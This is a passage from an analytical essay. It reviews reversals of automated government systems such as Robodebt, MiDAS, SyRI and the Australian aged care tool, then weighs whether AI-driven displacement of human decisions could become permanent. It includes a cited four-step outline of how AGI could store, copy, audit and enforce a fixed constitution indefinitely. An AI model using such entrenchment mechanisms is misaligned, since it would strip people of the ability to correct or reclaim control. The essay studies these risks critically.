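Until the process was automated, an officer made a basic investigation before deciding whether to send a letter, and the agency intervened in only about 20,000 cases a year, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Government to Pay $1.8 Billion Over Illegal Robodebt Extortion Scheme*. By Christmas 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, the legal magazine LSJ reports. In all, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Star's *Australian Robodebt scandal shows the risk of rule by algorithm* (2022) describes a five-year ordeal that began in 2016, when Nathan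 Kearney, a musician, knew his bill was wrong but could not reach a human in government to correct it.

Government lawyers had spotted the fault before the scheme began. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes the findings of a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), on this point. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the social services department warned that the law required officials to use people's actual fortnightly earnings. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging, and falsely said that the way officials assessed income would not change.

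Outsiders also found the fault soon, and by the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism. The legal scholar Terry Carney (2018) argued that the agency had always been responsible for establishing what people earned when they could not easily provide records. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual benefit decisions, repeatedly refused to accept averaging as proof of a debt, but the scheme ran until November 2019.

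The tribunal did not stop the scheme. People who appealed got a human decision, often a correct one, but each ruling settled only one person's debt while the computer went on producing others in the same way. A right of appeal, like the one the housing council might offer its applicants, can keep correcting individual decisions while the system that makes them goes unfixed. The Royal Commission later recommended publishing the tribunal's important first-instance rulings and making sure that senior officials saw them.

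Robodebt was a success by the government's own measure. It brought in an average of more than A$170 million a year, and ministers had expected the wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. In the model's terms, the system appeared to be doing better than the officials it replaced. That changed only when lawyers made the government owe back the money it had collected. In November 2019, the law firm Gordon Legal brought a class action, charging no fee unless it won and promising to pay any government legal costs its clients owed if they lost. Justice Murphy, who approved the first settlement, thought it unlikely that the case could have gone ahead without these terms. Also in November, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone.

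The government took longer to compensate people than to stop the scheme. In 2020 it cancelled the debts and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised, according to a summary by the financial regulator APRA (2024). ZDNet's *Federal Court approves AU$112m compensation in settlement for robo-debt failure* reports refunds of A$723.1 million by the end of March 2021. A settlement that year added A$112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen, and two of the victims sought to reopen the case. In 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, which the court approved in June 2026. The scheme was meant to save money, but the settlements will total up to A$660.5 million, in addition to the refunds.

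Most people who repaid an unlawful debt can now either take A$1,750 without proving any loss or try to prove a larger loss. The administrators expect to make the last payments in July 2028, thirteen years after Robodebt began. People still get nothing if they answered a Robodebt letter with payslips and the agency calculated their debt from those. The new settlement does cover close relatives who became mentally ill after a death that a false debt contributed to. Justice Beach approved the settlement but said that no sum could be adequate.

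### Exam grades, fraud findings and childcare benefits

The fastest reversal, in 2020, restored teachers' grades in England four days after a statistical model's results were released. The pandemic had led the British authorities to cancel school exams, and teachers estimated the grades their pupils would have got. In England, the model then adjusted the estimates for A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. It relied heavily on each school's past results and lowered nearly 40 per cent of the estimates. Pupils marched, and ministers went back to the teachers' grades. They could do so at once because teachers had already judged every pupil. By then, some pupils had lost places on courses that were filling up.

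*The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) summarises a Guardian article that connects the protest with decisions by British councils to drop algorithms that flagged benefit claims as possible fraud. Some of the organisations that gave up such systems had found that the systems did little to speed up their work.

Michigan's unemployment agency took longer to undo its automated decisions. From 2013 to 2015, its MiDAS system made fraud findings without an official's review, often because a claimant's records did not match an employer's. The state wrongly accused about 40,000 people and could demand penalties of up to four times the disputed benefit. When the agency checked some 22,000 of the fully automated findings, it overturned 93 per cent. Claimants' lawyers, a federal lawsuit and press coverage pushed the agency to put people back in charge of fraud findings. It refunded money,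 but the state did not agree to a $20 million settlement for the other harm until 2022. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) points out that Michigan and Australia both put the burden on accused people to prove their innocence, and links the two systems to bankruptcies, illness and family breakdown.

The Dutch social affairs ministry used a system called SyRI, which combined records from different agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The ministry did not notify the people it flagged, so nobody can say how many SyRI harmed. Civil liberties groups and other campaigners sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The ruling ended SyRI after about six years, without the campaigners having to show that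 its flags were wrong.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a less clear case of automation, since officials did much of the damage themselves. The tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which claims to examine, and the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials then demanded back a whole year's benefit over small mistakes, which left many families owing tens of thousands of euros. A lawyer, a few journalists and two persistent members of parliament exposed the scandal, which had harmed tens of thousands of parents. A parliamentary inquiry called it an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The government offered victims at least €30,000 each, but money could not undo the years that some of their children had spent in care.

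Human judges were part of the problem in that case. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing demands until October 2019, when it changed its reading of the law. A human court is useful to people harmed by a machine if its judges ask whether the rule itself is being applied fairly, which these judges were unwilling to do for years.

### What made it possible to go back

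Redden and colleagues searched more widely, asking experts and checking news and government documents in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. They found 61 automated systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled, 31 of which were already in use. Critical media coverage preceded 17 of those 31 cancellations, and 18 resulted from a government review or a legal challenge.

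The most common reason for the 61 cancellations was a public body's own doubt about whether the system worked, which contributed to 31 of them. Criticism or protest by civil society groups contributed to 26, media investigations to 24 and legal action to 19. Many cancellations had several causes. So governments do sometimes drop a system because it is failing at its job, as the model predicts. But governments in Australia and Michigan kept using their systems long after outsiders had shown them that the systems were failing.

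Automated decisions were easier to undo when people could see that they had been wronged. Every A-level pupil in England received a grade on the same morning and could compare it with what teachers had predicted, and thousands of them had the same complaint. Someone SyRI flagged might never find out. It also helped that the faults were easy to explain. A judge could set out the error in Robodebt in a paragraph, and a casual worker could demonstrate it with two payslips. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who notes that the scheme was "not technically an AI system". An AI that read each claimant's whole file and gave a different plausible reason for each refusal could make just as many mistakes, but its victims would find it harder to discover that they had anything in common.

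Each place also still had an older procedure to return to. Australian compliance staff could go back to asking for "additional proof", as The Conversation reports, and Michigan still had people who could assess a claim for fraud. The automated systems were recent, and if the cost of rebuilding grew by 8 per cent a year, it would have risen by only about 40 per cent while Robodebt was running. No government in these cases had to recreate a profession whose last members had retired, so the cases provide very little evidence of how a government would manage it.

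### An override that assessors lost

A dispute in Australia shows that good conditions are not always enough. Since November 2025, an algorithm called the Integrated Assessment Tool has decided how much publicly funded home care older Australians receive. Human assessors still examine applicants, but they can no longer override the result as they could in an earlier version of the system. According to Aged Care Guide, the government removed that power without consulting care providers or consumer advocates. By law, an official called a delegate makes the decision, but the delegate must follow methods set by the rules, according to an internal email released by the Australian Department of Health (2026).

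HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) reports that a 91-year-old man in Melbourne died during a ten-month wait that Australia's aged care algorithm had classed as acceptable. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* reports that about 800 people have asked for a review, and that Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, felt "fury" that the government had made its results binding. Among the outcomes that Aged Care Guide lists, reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, which is 59 per cent of the cases they settled on the merits. That share may overstate the error rate across all decisions, because people with good reason to complain are the most likely to ask for a review.

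In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, found that the health department had run the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the department had also failed to follow two recommendations of the Robodebt inquiry. One called for plain explanations, a route to review and public access to algorithms, and the other called for a body to audit automated decisions. The government had earlier accepted 56 of the inquiry's recommendations, at least in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, and had promised to put people ["back at the centre of human services"]. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that in November a Senate committee called for an immediate change in the law to let assessors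 override the algorithm.

Restoring the override would cost almost nothing in recruitment or training, so under the model the government should need only a slight reason to do it. It has instead offered a review route for exceptional circumstances, due in January 2027, and an independent review later that year. The obstacle seems to be the aged care budget. The department says that funds are limited and that a standard method shares them out consistently and fairly. This concern is reasonable, because assessors who could raise their own clients' awards might do so at the expense of people with stricter assessors. The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct, so it is also unknown how often an override would improve them.

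*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) distinguishes abandoning an algorithm, which means ending that kind of automation, from repairing it. Australia abandoned Robodebt but has so far chosen repair in aged care. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* notes that the National Disability Insurance Scheme is also moving towards computer-guided tools that generate people's budgets. A country can thoroughly undo one system, hold a public inquiry into it and still automate more decisions than before.

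South Africa's High Court has gone further, though its ruling is under appeal. In 2020, the country set up a digital programme to decide who qualified for the Social Relief of Distress grant. Campaigners and a think tank challenged the programme's automated vetting, and the court found it unconstitutional and invalid. The Supreme Court of Appeal had yet to hear the government's appeal in August 2026, according to allAfrica's *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant* (2026).

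### The systems nobody complains about

All these histories come from systems that failed in public, so they are a poor sample of automated systems in general. Suppose governments run 1,000 automated systems. A hundred make scandalous mistakes, and governments eventually withdraw 60 of those. The other 900 are fast and accurate but leave people with less control, and governments withdraw none of them. Anyone who studied only the 60 withdrawals might conclude that democracies are fairly good at taking decisions back, even though governments had withdrawn only 6 per cent of all their systems.

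The share of automated systems that governments have cancelled is unknown. Redden and colleagues counted 61 cancelled systems, but nobody had a full list of the systems in use to compare them with, and governments mostly did not publish one. Governments may also cancel systems more often than this count suggests, because a department that quietly lets a contract lapse when its staff dislike the software gets no press coverage and would probably not appear among the 61.

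A system that works well also removes most of the conditions that made the known reversals possible. It produces few victims, and they have little in common, so lawyers who work for a share of the damages have little to pursue and journalists have few ruined families to interview. All citizens lose influence over how the system decides, but each loses only a little. The older procedure also gets harder to restore every year. Robodebt's victims needed nearly three years from the first public outcry to stop a scheme that was plainly unlawful, and it is hard to see who would fight that long against one that was lawful and popular.

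### Withdrawn on principle

A government withdrawing an automated system even though it worked would be better evidence that people can take back control. Most of the possible examples don't meet that standard. Eighteen of the 61 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoria, mainly on police use of facial recognition. Redden and colleagues count 13 American cities that banned the technology, but the cities objected to bias and inaccuracy, and some might have accepted a system without those faults.

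Between 2012 and 2015, New Zealand officials explored using a tool to predict which children were at risk of abuse or neglect. The responsible minister then refused to allow a study that would have scored newborn babies and tracked what happened to them, writing that they were not "lab rats". Her objection was ethical, so better predictions would not have answered it. After an outcry over surveillance, Denmark decided not to pursue a scheme in the municipality of Gladsaxe that would have used family data to identify vulnerable children. Both governments rejected a system before they had come to rely on it, which in the terms of the model is the easy decision.

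Flint withdrew a tool that successfully located defective water pipes. But residents wanted the city to check their own streets, and few were defending human judgement for its own sake.

Germany's voting machines are a better case, though they were simple computers rather than AI. About two million people used them in the federal election of 2005. Two voters complained, and in 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that using the machines had been unconstitutional. Germany went back to paper ballots. The court had no evidence that the machines had miscounted, and it let the election result stand. It ruled against them because an ordinary citizen must be able to check the essential steps of an election without technical expertise, and nobody could do that by looking at a machine.

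So a state can give up working voting machines because people cannot check what they do. Going back was easy in this case. Most polling stations had never stopped counting by hand, so many volunteers still knew how, and voters only had to wait slightly longer for results. Claimants would lose much more if a benefits ministry gave up an AI system that had cut their wait from eight months to a day, and the ministry might have no staff left who remembered how to decide their cases.

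## When the displacement of people would become permanent

A benefits ministry that had lost all its assessors could still train new ones, so its loss of human judgement would be permanent only if something prevented every later government from doing so. Sienicki and Sienicki include this condition in their definition of permanent disempowerment. People must lose both their influence and any realistic means of regaining it, and delegation alone removes only their influence.

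### Unlikely to change, or unable to

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the definition of lock-in that most later writers start from. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run fate was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. Human extinction would qualify, as would an event after which every powerful actor held values from a narrow range and was very unlikely to adopt any others.

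The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier described lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of the future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it raises the question of who is unable to make the changes. Suppose AI guards enforce a country's constitution and their makers designed them to dislike any amendment. Nothing stops the guards from amending it, but they never will. A definition based on likelihood counts this as lock-in without settling what the guards "can" do. Finnveden and colleagues admit a drawback of this definition, which is that it treats a dictator who freezes his first idea of a good society much like a people who have reflected for centuries and are unlikely to change their minds.

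In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) thinks this is the best available definition of lock-in, but he prefers the term in his title. "Lock-in" suggests a trap that nobody can leave, whereas in the cases that worry him most, the people in power could change course and don't. It also suggests that society stands still, but a country's institutions might change beyond recognition over a thousand years and still owe their general direction to one event at the start. There is also no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary path dependence, since uncertainty can shrink by any amount. MacAskill therefore looks for effects that might easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably make the future better or worse.

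On either account, we should ask how likely people are to take back control of a government run by AI, this year and each year after.

### "Irreversible" as arithmetic

Suppose the reversal chance, the probability in a given year that people take back the decisions they have handed over, is always 2 per cent. The probability that they have still not done so after t years is:

0.98^t

Such an arrangement has a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century and less than a 2 per cent chance of lasting two. It could outlast everyone who voted for it, but it would not be permanent.

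Now suppose the chance starts at 2 per cent and halves every decade, so that it is 1 per cent a year in the second decade, 0.5 per cent in the third, and so on:

P(never reversed) = 0.98^10 × 0.99^10 × 0.995^10 × … ≈ 0.67

If the yearly chance of reversal drops once a decade, there is about a 67 per cent chance that reversal never comes, even though it remains possible every year. Over half of the total chance of reversal falls in the first ten years. If the yearly chance instead falls slightly each year, the chance that reversal never comes is about 74 per cent.

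The result is very different if the chance of reversal falls more slowly, to a half of its starting value after ten years, a third after twenty, a quarter after thirty and so on. Reversal is then certain to come eventually, though there is a 39 per cent chance that it would not have happened after a thousand years. In both cases the chance falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent over the first decade, so someone watching during that time could not tell which decline was under way.

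Nobody can measure the chances of reversal. But anyone who calls a loss permanent has to argue that the chance of reversing it keeps falling fast enough, not just that it is low.

Lost skills would lower the yearly chance of reversing the displacement for a while. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how people lose abilities they have delegated to AI, and finds that undoing a decade of delegation would take centuries of practice without AI. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, since computer programming grew from almost nothing into a mass profession within a few decades. In any case, lost skills can lower the chance only so far, because rebuilding an office gets no harder once its last assessor has retired. If the chance levelled off at even 0.1 per cent a year, reversal would still come eventually, probably after several centuries. The chance would keep falling towards zero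 only if something kept making reversal harder.

### How machines could keep a constitution

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could do this. They claim it would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They do not claim that anyone is likely to build one. Suppose a government or alliance with unrivalled military power wanted to fix a constitution for ever. It could proceed in four steps:

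1. Store the goal. A written constitution leaves gaps, and nobody can ask its dead authors what they would have thought of a new technology. The government could instead train an AGI to understand the constitution in detail, including how its drafters would settle awkward cases, and preserve that AGI.
2. Copy it. Copies in many places would survive any local disaster, and comparing them would reveal errors. If each of three copies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a given digit wrong, independently of the others, the majority will be wrong about 3 times in a million. With five copies, it will be wrong about once in 100 million.
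3. Check working systems against the original. AI that does a job has to learn, and learning could shift its goals even if every digit is stored correctly. The institution could often reset its systems to a tested state, have fresher copies supervise those that had learned more, and start up the original to rule on hard cases. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.
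4. Enforce it. Police and military machines would obey the constitution and prevent anyone from building rivals that did not. If AI also did every other essential job, people could not threaten the institution by refusing to work.

Enforcement might be cheap. In 2022, renting computing power probably similar to that of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so a rich state could eventually afford a machine to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues doubt it would need to go that far. The state might only have to control access to weapons and stop people from leaving to found a rival power in space.

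The third step is the weakest. Finnveden and colleagues find the arguments about storing information and preventing disruption solid, but they are less sure that AI systems would acquire and keep the intended goals. The economist Robin Hanson is more doubtful. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members and still change their values, and that software never dies but "consistently rots".

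These examples do show that living forever is not enough to keep values fixed. But Finnveden and colleagues rely on a check that firms don't have. The institution could restore an earlier AI system from a backup and ask whether it approves of what the institution has become. As a drastic fallback, if some argument kept changing the systems' views, the institution could keep them away from it, and might even halt progress in philosophy or technology. An institution that refused to learn could be very stable, but only if it had no rivals that were still learning.

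The plan does not require a world ruler. One country could carry it out within its borders, or two could sign a treaty that the AI systems in both armies would enforce. Each country would need a way to inspect the other's systems, which nobody can yet do reliably enough for such a treaty.

### What used to bring regimes down

MacAskill compares political change to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. If the comparison fits, the fact that no regime has lasted forever is weaker evidence than it seems that none will. Whether it fits depends on what has caused political change so far and whether those causes would continue.

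Death is the most obvious cause. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, argued that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist China and the Soviet Union. If Stalin could have left behind an AI that closely imitated him, and copied it into every post in the army and police, he would not have needed a successor. But ending death might matter less than this suggests. Finnveden and colleagues also mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most dictators lose power in other ways first.

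Many rulers lose power to rebellion, which would be much harder against loyal machines. Rulers also make mistakes, such as promoting a rival or misjudging a harvest, and better forecasting could prevent many of these. New technology has upset regimes too. The printing press, for example, helped spread Protestantism. That source of change would end only if people discovered nearly everything there is to discover, which may never happen.

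Foreign rivals are harder to remove. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war and ended after 12 years. Japan had almost given up guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853. Rivals can also weaken a regime without fighting it. Caplan thinks Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier.

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, expects competition between societies to outlast the other sources of change. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he suggests that it might still end if one power got so far ahead in AI that it dominated the rest, if the great powers divided up territory and kept to the agreement, or if defence became much easier than attack.

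### Lock-in escape velocity

A government could solve these problems in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably keep power for 10 years. They use that time to secure their power for the next 20 years, and those 20 years to secure it for the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could then come well before anyone had the technology to make a regime permanent.

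The image makes the process sound more certain than it is. If the leaders had a 90 per cent chance of getting through each stage, their chance of still being in power after ten stages, or 10,230 years, would be 35 per cent, and it would keep falling. If their risk of failure instead halved at each stage, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, they would have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. As with the chance of reversal, the risk has to fall quickly enough, and staying in power for a long time does not prove that it is doing so.

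Leaders also have to keep wanting power. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), MacAskill writes that bad forms of lock-in could happen gradually, without anyone starting from a grand long-term plan. But a reader, Jacob Watts, commented that the example seems to assume the leaders' motives stay the same. Even leaders without a plan must choose at each stage to entrench themselves further, and a successor who preferred to hold an election could end the process.

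### When people stop wanting control back

Citizens' motives can change as well. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for cases where people stop wanting what they cannot have. Someone who grew up in a town where software had always allocated school places might find it odd to debate those decisions at a public meeting. If enough people felt this way, the chance of reversal could keep falling even though nobody was preventing it.

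In MacAskill's most extreme version, governments or parents can choose the values of the next generation, whether human or artificial. A dictatorship that chose its citizens' values would hardly need surveillance because they would sincerely support it. People might also alter their own minds so that they could never doubt their religion or party. No existing technology can do either of these things to human minds.

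A milder process needs only ordinary conversation with AI. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a group of people who consult the same AI system. The AI learns what they believe and repeats it to them. Each person becomes more confident because they take this as independent evidence, although it partly echoes their own opinion. The AI then learns from their greater confidence, and the cycle continues.

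Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own. The group is certain to settle on a false belief if:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. At or below the threshold, everyone eventually reaches the truth. The result depends on people never noticing that their own opinions are coming back to them. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, and that fact-checking and AI's own discoveries help move people toward the truth.

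Evidence from real conversations is suggestive but mixed. After the release of some new GPT models, the range of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly and stayed lower, though in other cases it grew. People may simply have started using the new models for different tasks. Still, feedback between AI models and their users could spread the belief that machines decide better than people, and that belief would be hard to test once people no longer made the decisions.

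Contentment is also a poor guide to whether people have lost anything. If citizens had lived under both kinds of government and preferred the automated one, their reasons would deserve respect, but the same preference would be much weaker evidence if they had never seen an alternative.

However, people can still want a say in government that they have never had. Women in many countries grew up without the vote and demanded it. But they could see that men had it, and people in a fully automated state might have nobody to compare themselves with unless some other country had kept human officials.

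### A loss with no author

Most of these accounts begin with someone who wants permanence, such as a dictator or a dominant alliance. The drift towards efficient government doesn't begin that way. A minister who buys a system to shorten the queue for disability benefits has no interest in making it permanent, and no one is there to stop her successor from replacing it. Competition also tends to produce change, as suppliers fail and governments copy each other's new ideas. Drift by itself also wouldn't maintain Moon and Boudreaux's end state, in which one coalition controls every choice.

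Even so, competition can make one change permanent while everything else keeps changing. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His main example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, so they became more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. After thousands of years, nearly everyone farmed. Crops, empires and religions came and went, but the population was soon far too large to go back to hunting and gathering.

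Assadi describes two ways competition could make its effects permanent. If technology stopped advancing, the most competitive practices at that point could stay dominant indefinitely. Competition could also change what the competitors value, so that when someone finally had the chance to choose, competition would already have shaped their choice. Either could happen to an army or an economy that had to match its rivals' use of AI. A benefits office, which has no direct rivals, is much less exposed.

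Governments might also acquire most of what lock-in requires for ordinary reasons. Finnveden and colleagues remark that error correction and copies in several places are sensible precautions whatever an institution's values. A pensions ministry would want both so that it could pay people after a flood, and it would want to be able to reset a faulty system to a tested version. Governments could therefore drift into much of the first three steps of Finnveden and colleagues' plan without anyone intending to make a constitution permanent. They would not drift into the fourth, because a ministry's backups would not stop parliament from replacing the system.

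A later government could take that last step. It might inherit automated police, clerks and tax collectors from predecessors who only wanted to save money, and then decide to stay in office. MacAskill expects rulers to have strong reasons to secure their power at least temporarily if AI brings very rapid change, and some of the measures they would use, such as wide surveillance, would also help protect the public from new weapons. This is the most plausible route from drift to lock-in, because it requires only one ambitious government and no earlier plan.

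The displacement of people might have many chances to become permanent. Suppose that in each year of automated government there is a 2 per cent chance of reversal and a 0.1 per cent chance that somebody makes the arrangement permanent. The chance that permanence comes first is only about 5 per cent. But if the country automates again after each reversal, permanence becomes more likely than not after fifteen rounds of automation. Finnveden and colleagues and Karnofsky both make the general point that an open society can still close later, but a closed one may never reopen. The argument assumes that the yearly risk of permanence does not shrink. If people learned from each round and the risk fell fast enough, they might avoid permanent displacement altogether.

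Finnveden and colleagues also think values might settle with little effort by anyone. They imagine a world where technology has stopped advancing, people no longer die of old age, anyone can easily give AI any lasting goal, and no goal gives its holders a competitive advantage. Together, those conditions would remove most causes of change, but no government is close to creating them by automating its offices.

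### Why it might stay open

Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, doubts that gradual disempowerment would last. In rough notes titled *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, he argues that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond, with powerful AI to help them, while a takeover or coup might not. In the most extreme case, where everyone has lost power, everyone would have a strong reason to get it back. The leaders of a few governments and AI companies could probably coordinate, since they are few and deal with each other repeatedly.

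Davidson accepts that most people could lose power while a small elite kept it. But he guesses that if developers solved the technical problem of alignment, a future in which all humans lost power would be ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

This argument is strongest for losses that people notice and mind. It is weaker for a state that works well, since governments have so far undone automated systems mostly when those systems failed in public. Davidson also makes the strongest case he can against his own argument and finds it more convincing than he expected. In that scenario, people adopt beliefs that justify what competition already rewards. They care less about the distant future and choose AI systems that play down the danger, so truthful warnings are available but unpopular.

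The number of countries may be a better safeguard. If five independent blocs each had a 67 per cent chance of never taking back control, the chance that none ever would is about 13 per cent. With twenty blocs, it would be about 0.03 per cent. This supports Jedlička's doubt that disempowerment would be global. In practice the blocs would not be independent, because they would buy similar systems and face the same competitors. A bloc that went back to slower human government would also have to survive. Some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life, but they were protected for a long time because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

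Assadi names three conditions that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defence. He suggests estimating the chance that each will be absent, given that the earlier ones are absent, and multiplying the three. If each chance were 50 per cent, the result would be 12.5 per cent, which he would treat as a lower limit on the probability of an evolutionary future, one that competition decides. It is a lower limit only if nothing else could prevent such a future, and people would not necessarily have lost control of the state in it.

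The same three conditions would also make deliberate lock-in easier. A world government would have no rivals able to topple it, a treaty enforced by AI could bind later generations, and strong defences would protect a tyrant as well as a democracy. Hanson guesses that central powers set up to restrain competition would make values converge much faster than competition would. Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, warns that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. So a measure that stops drift may create an institution that could do more harm than drift would. Assadi thinks coordination between countries may be more promising than a world government. This seems right, because coordination leaves more people able to object.

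Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point in his argument that this could be the most important century in history, and says he is "far from confident" in his thinking about it. He distinguishes three possible futures. In one, governments lock in whatever features of society they like. In another, competition continues, but the most productive and aggressive beings predictably take over. In the third, the future stays open, though he adds that people may have to protect that openness deliberately.

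Drift alone therefore seems unlikely to make displacement permanent soon. But it could reduce the chance of reversal for long enough that someone who wanted to make it permanent would find much of the work already done.

### Human control for ever

A rule that secured human control for all time would also be lock-in. Before the rule, people might end up governing themselves or might hand over power for good; afterwards, only the first outcome would remain likely. The same mechanisms that could keep a tyrant's constitution in force could enforce this rule. Finnveden and colleagues include democratic decision-making by civilisation among the goals that an AGI could preserve for millions of years.

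They think it could be good to make an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting and moral reflection. MacAskill calls the underlying problem the "lock-in paradox" in a passage Hanson quotes. People may need to lock in some institutions to prevent far more from being locked in. A permanent right to vote, like a bill of rights, would leave later generations free to change most other things.

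But the rule would still bind people who had no part in making it, and the people who made it could be wrong. Later generations might have good evidence that AI governed more justly, or might come to believe that some AI systems deserved the vote. If "human control" meant that only humans could ever hold power, the rule would forbid those generations from acting on either conclusion. If it meant that people must always be able to take power back, they could delegate as much as they liked for as long as they liked, but never irrevocably.

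## Rules that keep human decisions and reversal possible

A constitutional guarantee that people may always take power back would be of little use if nobody still knew how to decide a disability claim. Keeping the guarantee usable requires routine rules about reviews, staffing and renewal dates. Some of these rules protect human judgement while a government automates, and others protect the means of restoring that judgement. All of them take time or money, so a government trying to save either will always have a reason to drop them.

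### Europe's right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is meant to keep human judgement in important decisions. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), it applies under three conditions. A decision must have been made about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects or significantly affect the person.

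In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an office to avoid Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, by having an official sign whatever the machine produces. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that sells lenders a score predicting whether someone will repay a loan. As Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains, the court held that SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which the lender "draws strongly". The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so nobody has to invoke it. By the same reasoning, a fraud score that a benefits office nearly always follows could count as an automated decision, even if an official signs the letter. According to Mondaq, the court added in February 2025 that organisations must describe the procedure they actually applied,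 so that people can understand which of their data it used and how.

The right has a large gap for governments. It allows automated decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that a national law authorises, provided the law includes safeguards. Danaher notes a similar exception in the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced. For public agencies, then, Article 22 is mainly a requirement to get parliament's approval first. That still has some value, because a minister who needs a law has to defend the plan in public.

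Article 22 is also hard to enforce. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, human intervention takes a decision outside the article only if it involves real reflection. A claimant would struggle to find out whether an official reflected for an hour or signed after three minutes, and even officials who sincerely try to review a decision often miss the machine's mistakes.

The European Commission proposed loosening the article in November 2025, as part of a package to simplify digital rules. The campaign group EDRi objects in *Beyond Simplification* (2026) that the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. Under the proposal, a company could also call automation "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. A compromise text among member states kept the prohibition but accepted much the same change for contracts,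 according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed on their overall negotiating position in October 2026, when the European Parliament had not yet settled its own.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems, including those that decide who qualifies for public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes being able to override an output or stop the system. The article also lists automation bias as something overseers should watch for. These duties will give overseers the power to disagree with the system, but not the time or a reason to do so. The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier moved the date to 2 December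 2027 for stand-alone systems, the National Law Review reports. Systems built into products have until 2 August 2028, according to the trade body Leaseurope.

Some lawyers want a stronger right in court, the right to a human judge. Farooqui argues in *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* that the right to a fair trial in human rights treaties already implies this, and that states should make it explicit. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's expert on judicial independence, and the body that represents European lawyers take a similar view. But Farooqui's wording would let human judges either make final rulings or "superintend" them, so a judge could satisfy it by superintending forty rulings in a morning without deciding any of the cases.

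### Counting people and testing what they can do

Moon and Boudreaux propose minimum levels of human presence in any coalition able to decide high-stakes matters such as democratic governance, military operations and critical infrastructure. In a committee of five that decides by majority vote, any three members can carry a motion. Requiring at least one person in every group of three would allow two AI members on the committee. Requiring a human majority in every group of three would allow only one, since two AI members could carry a motion with a single human vote.

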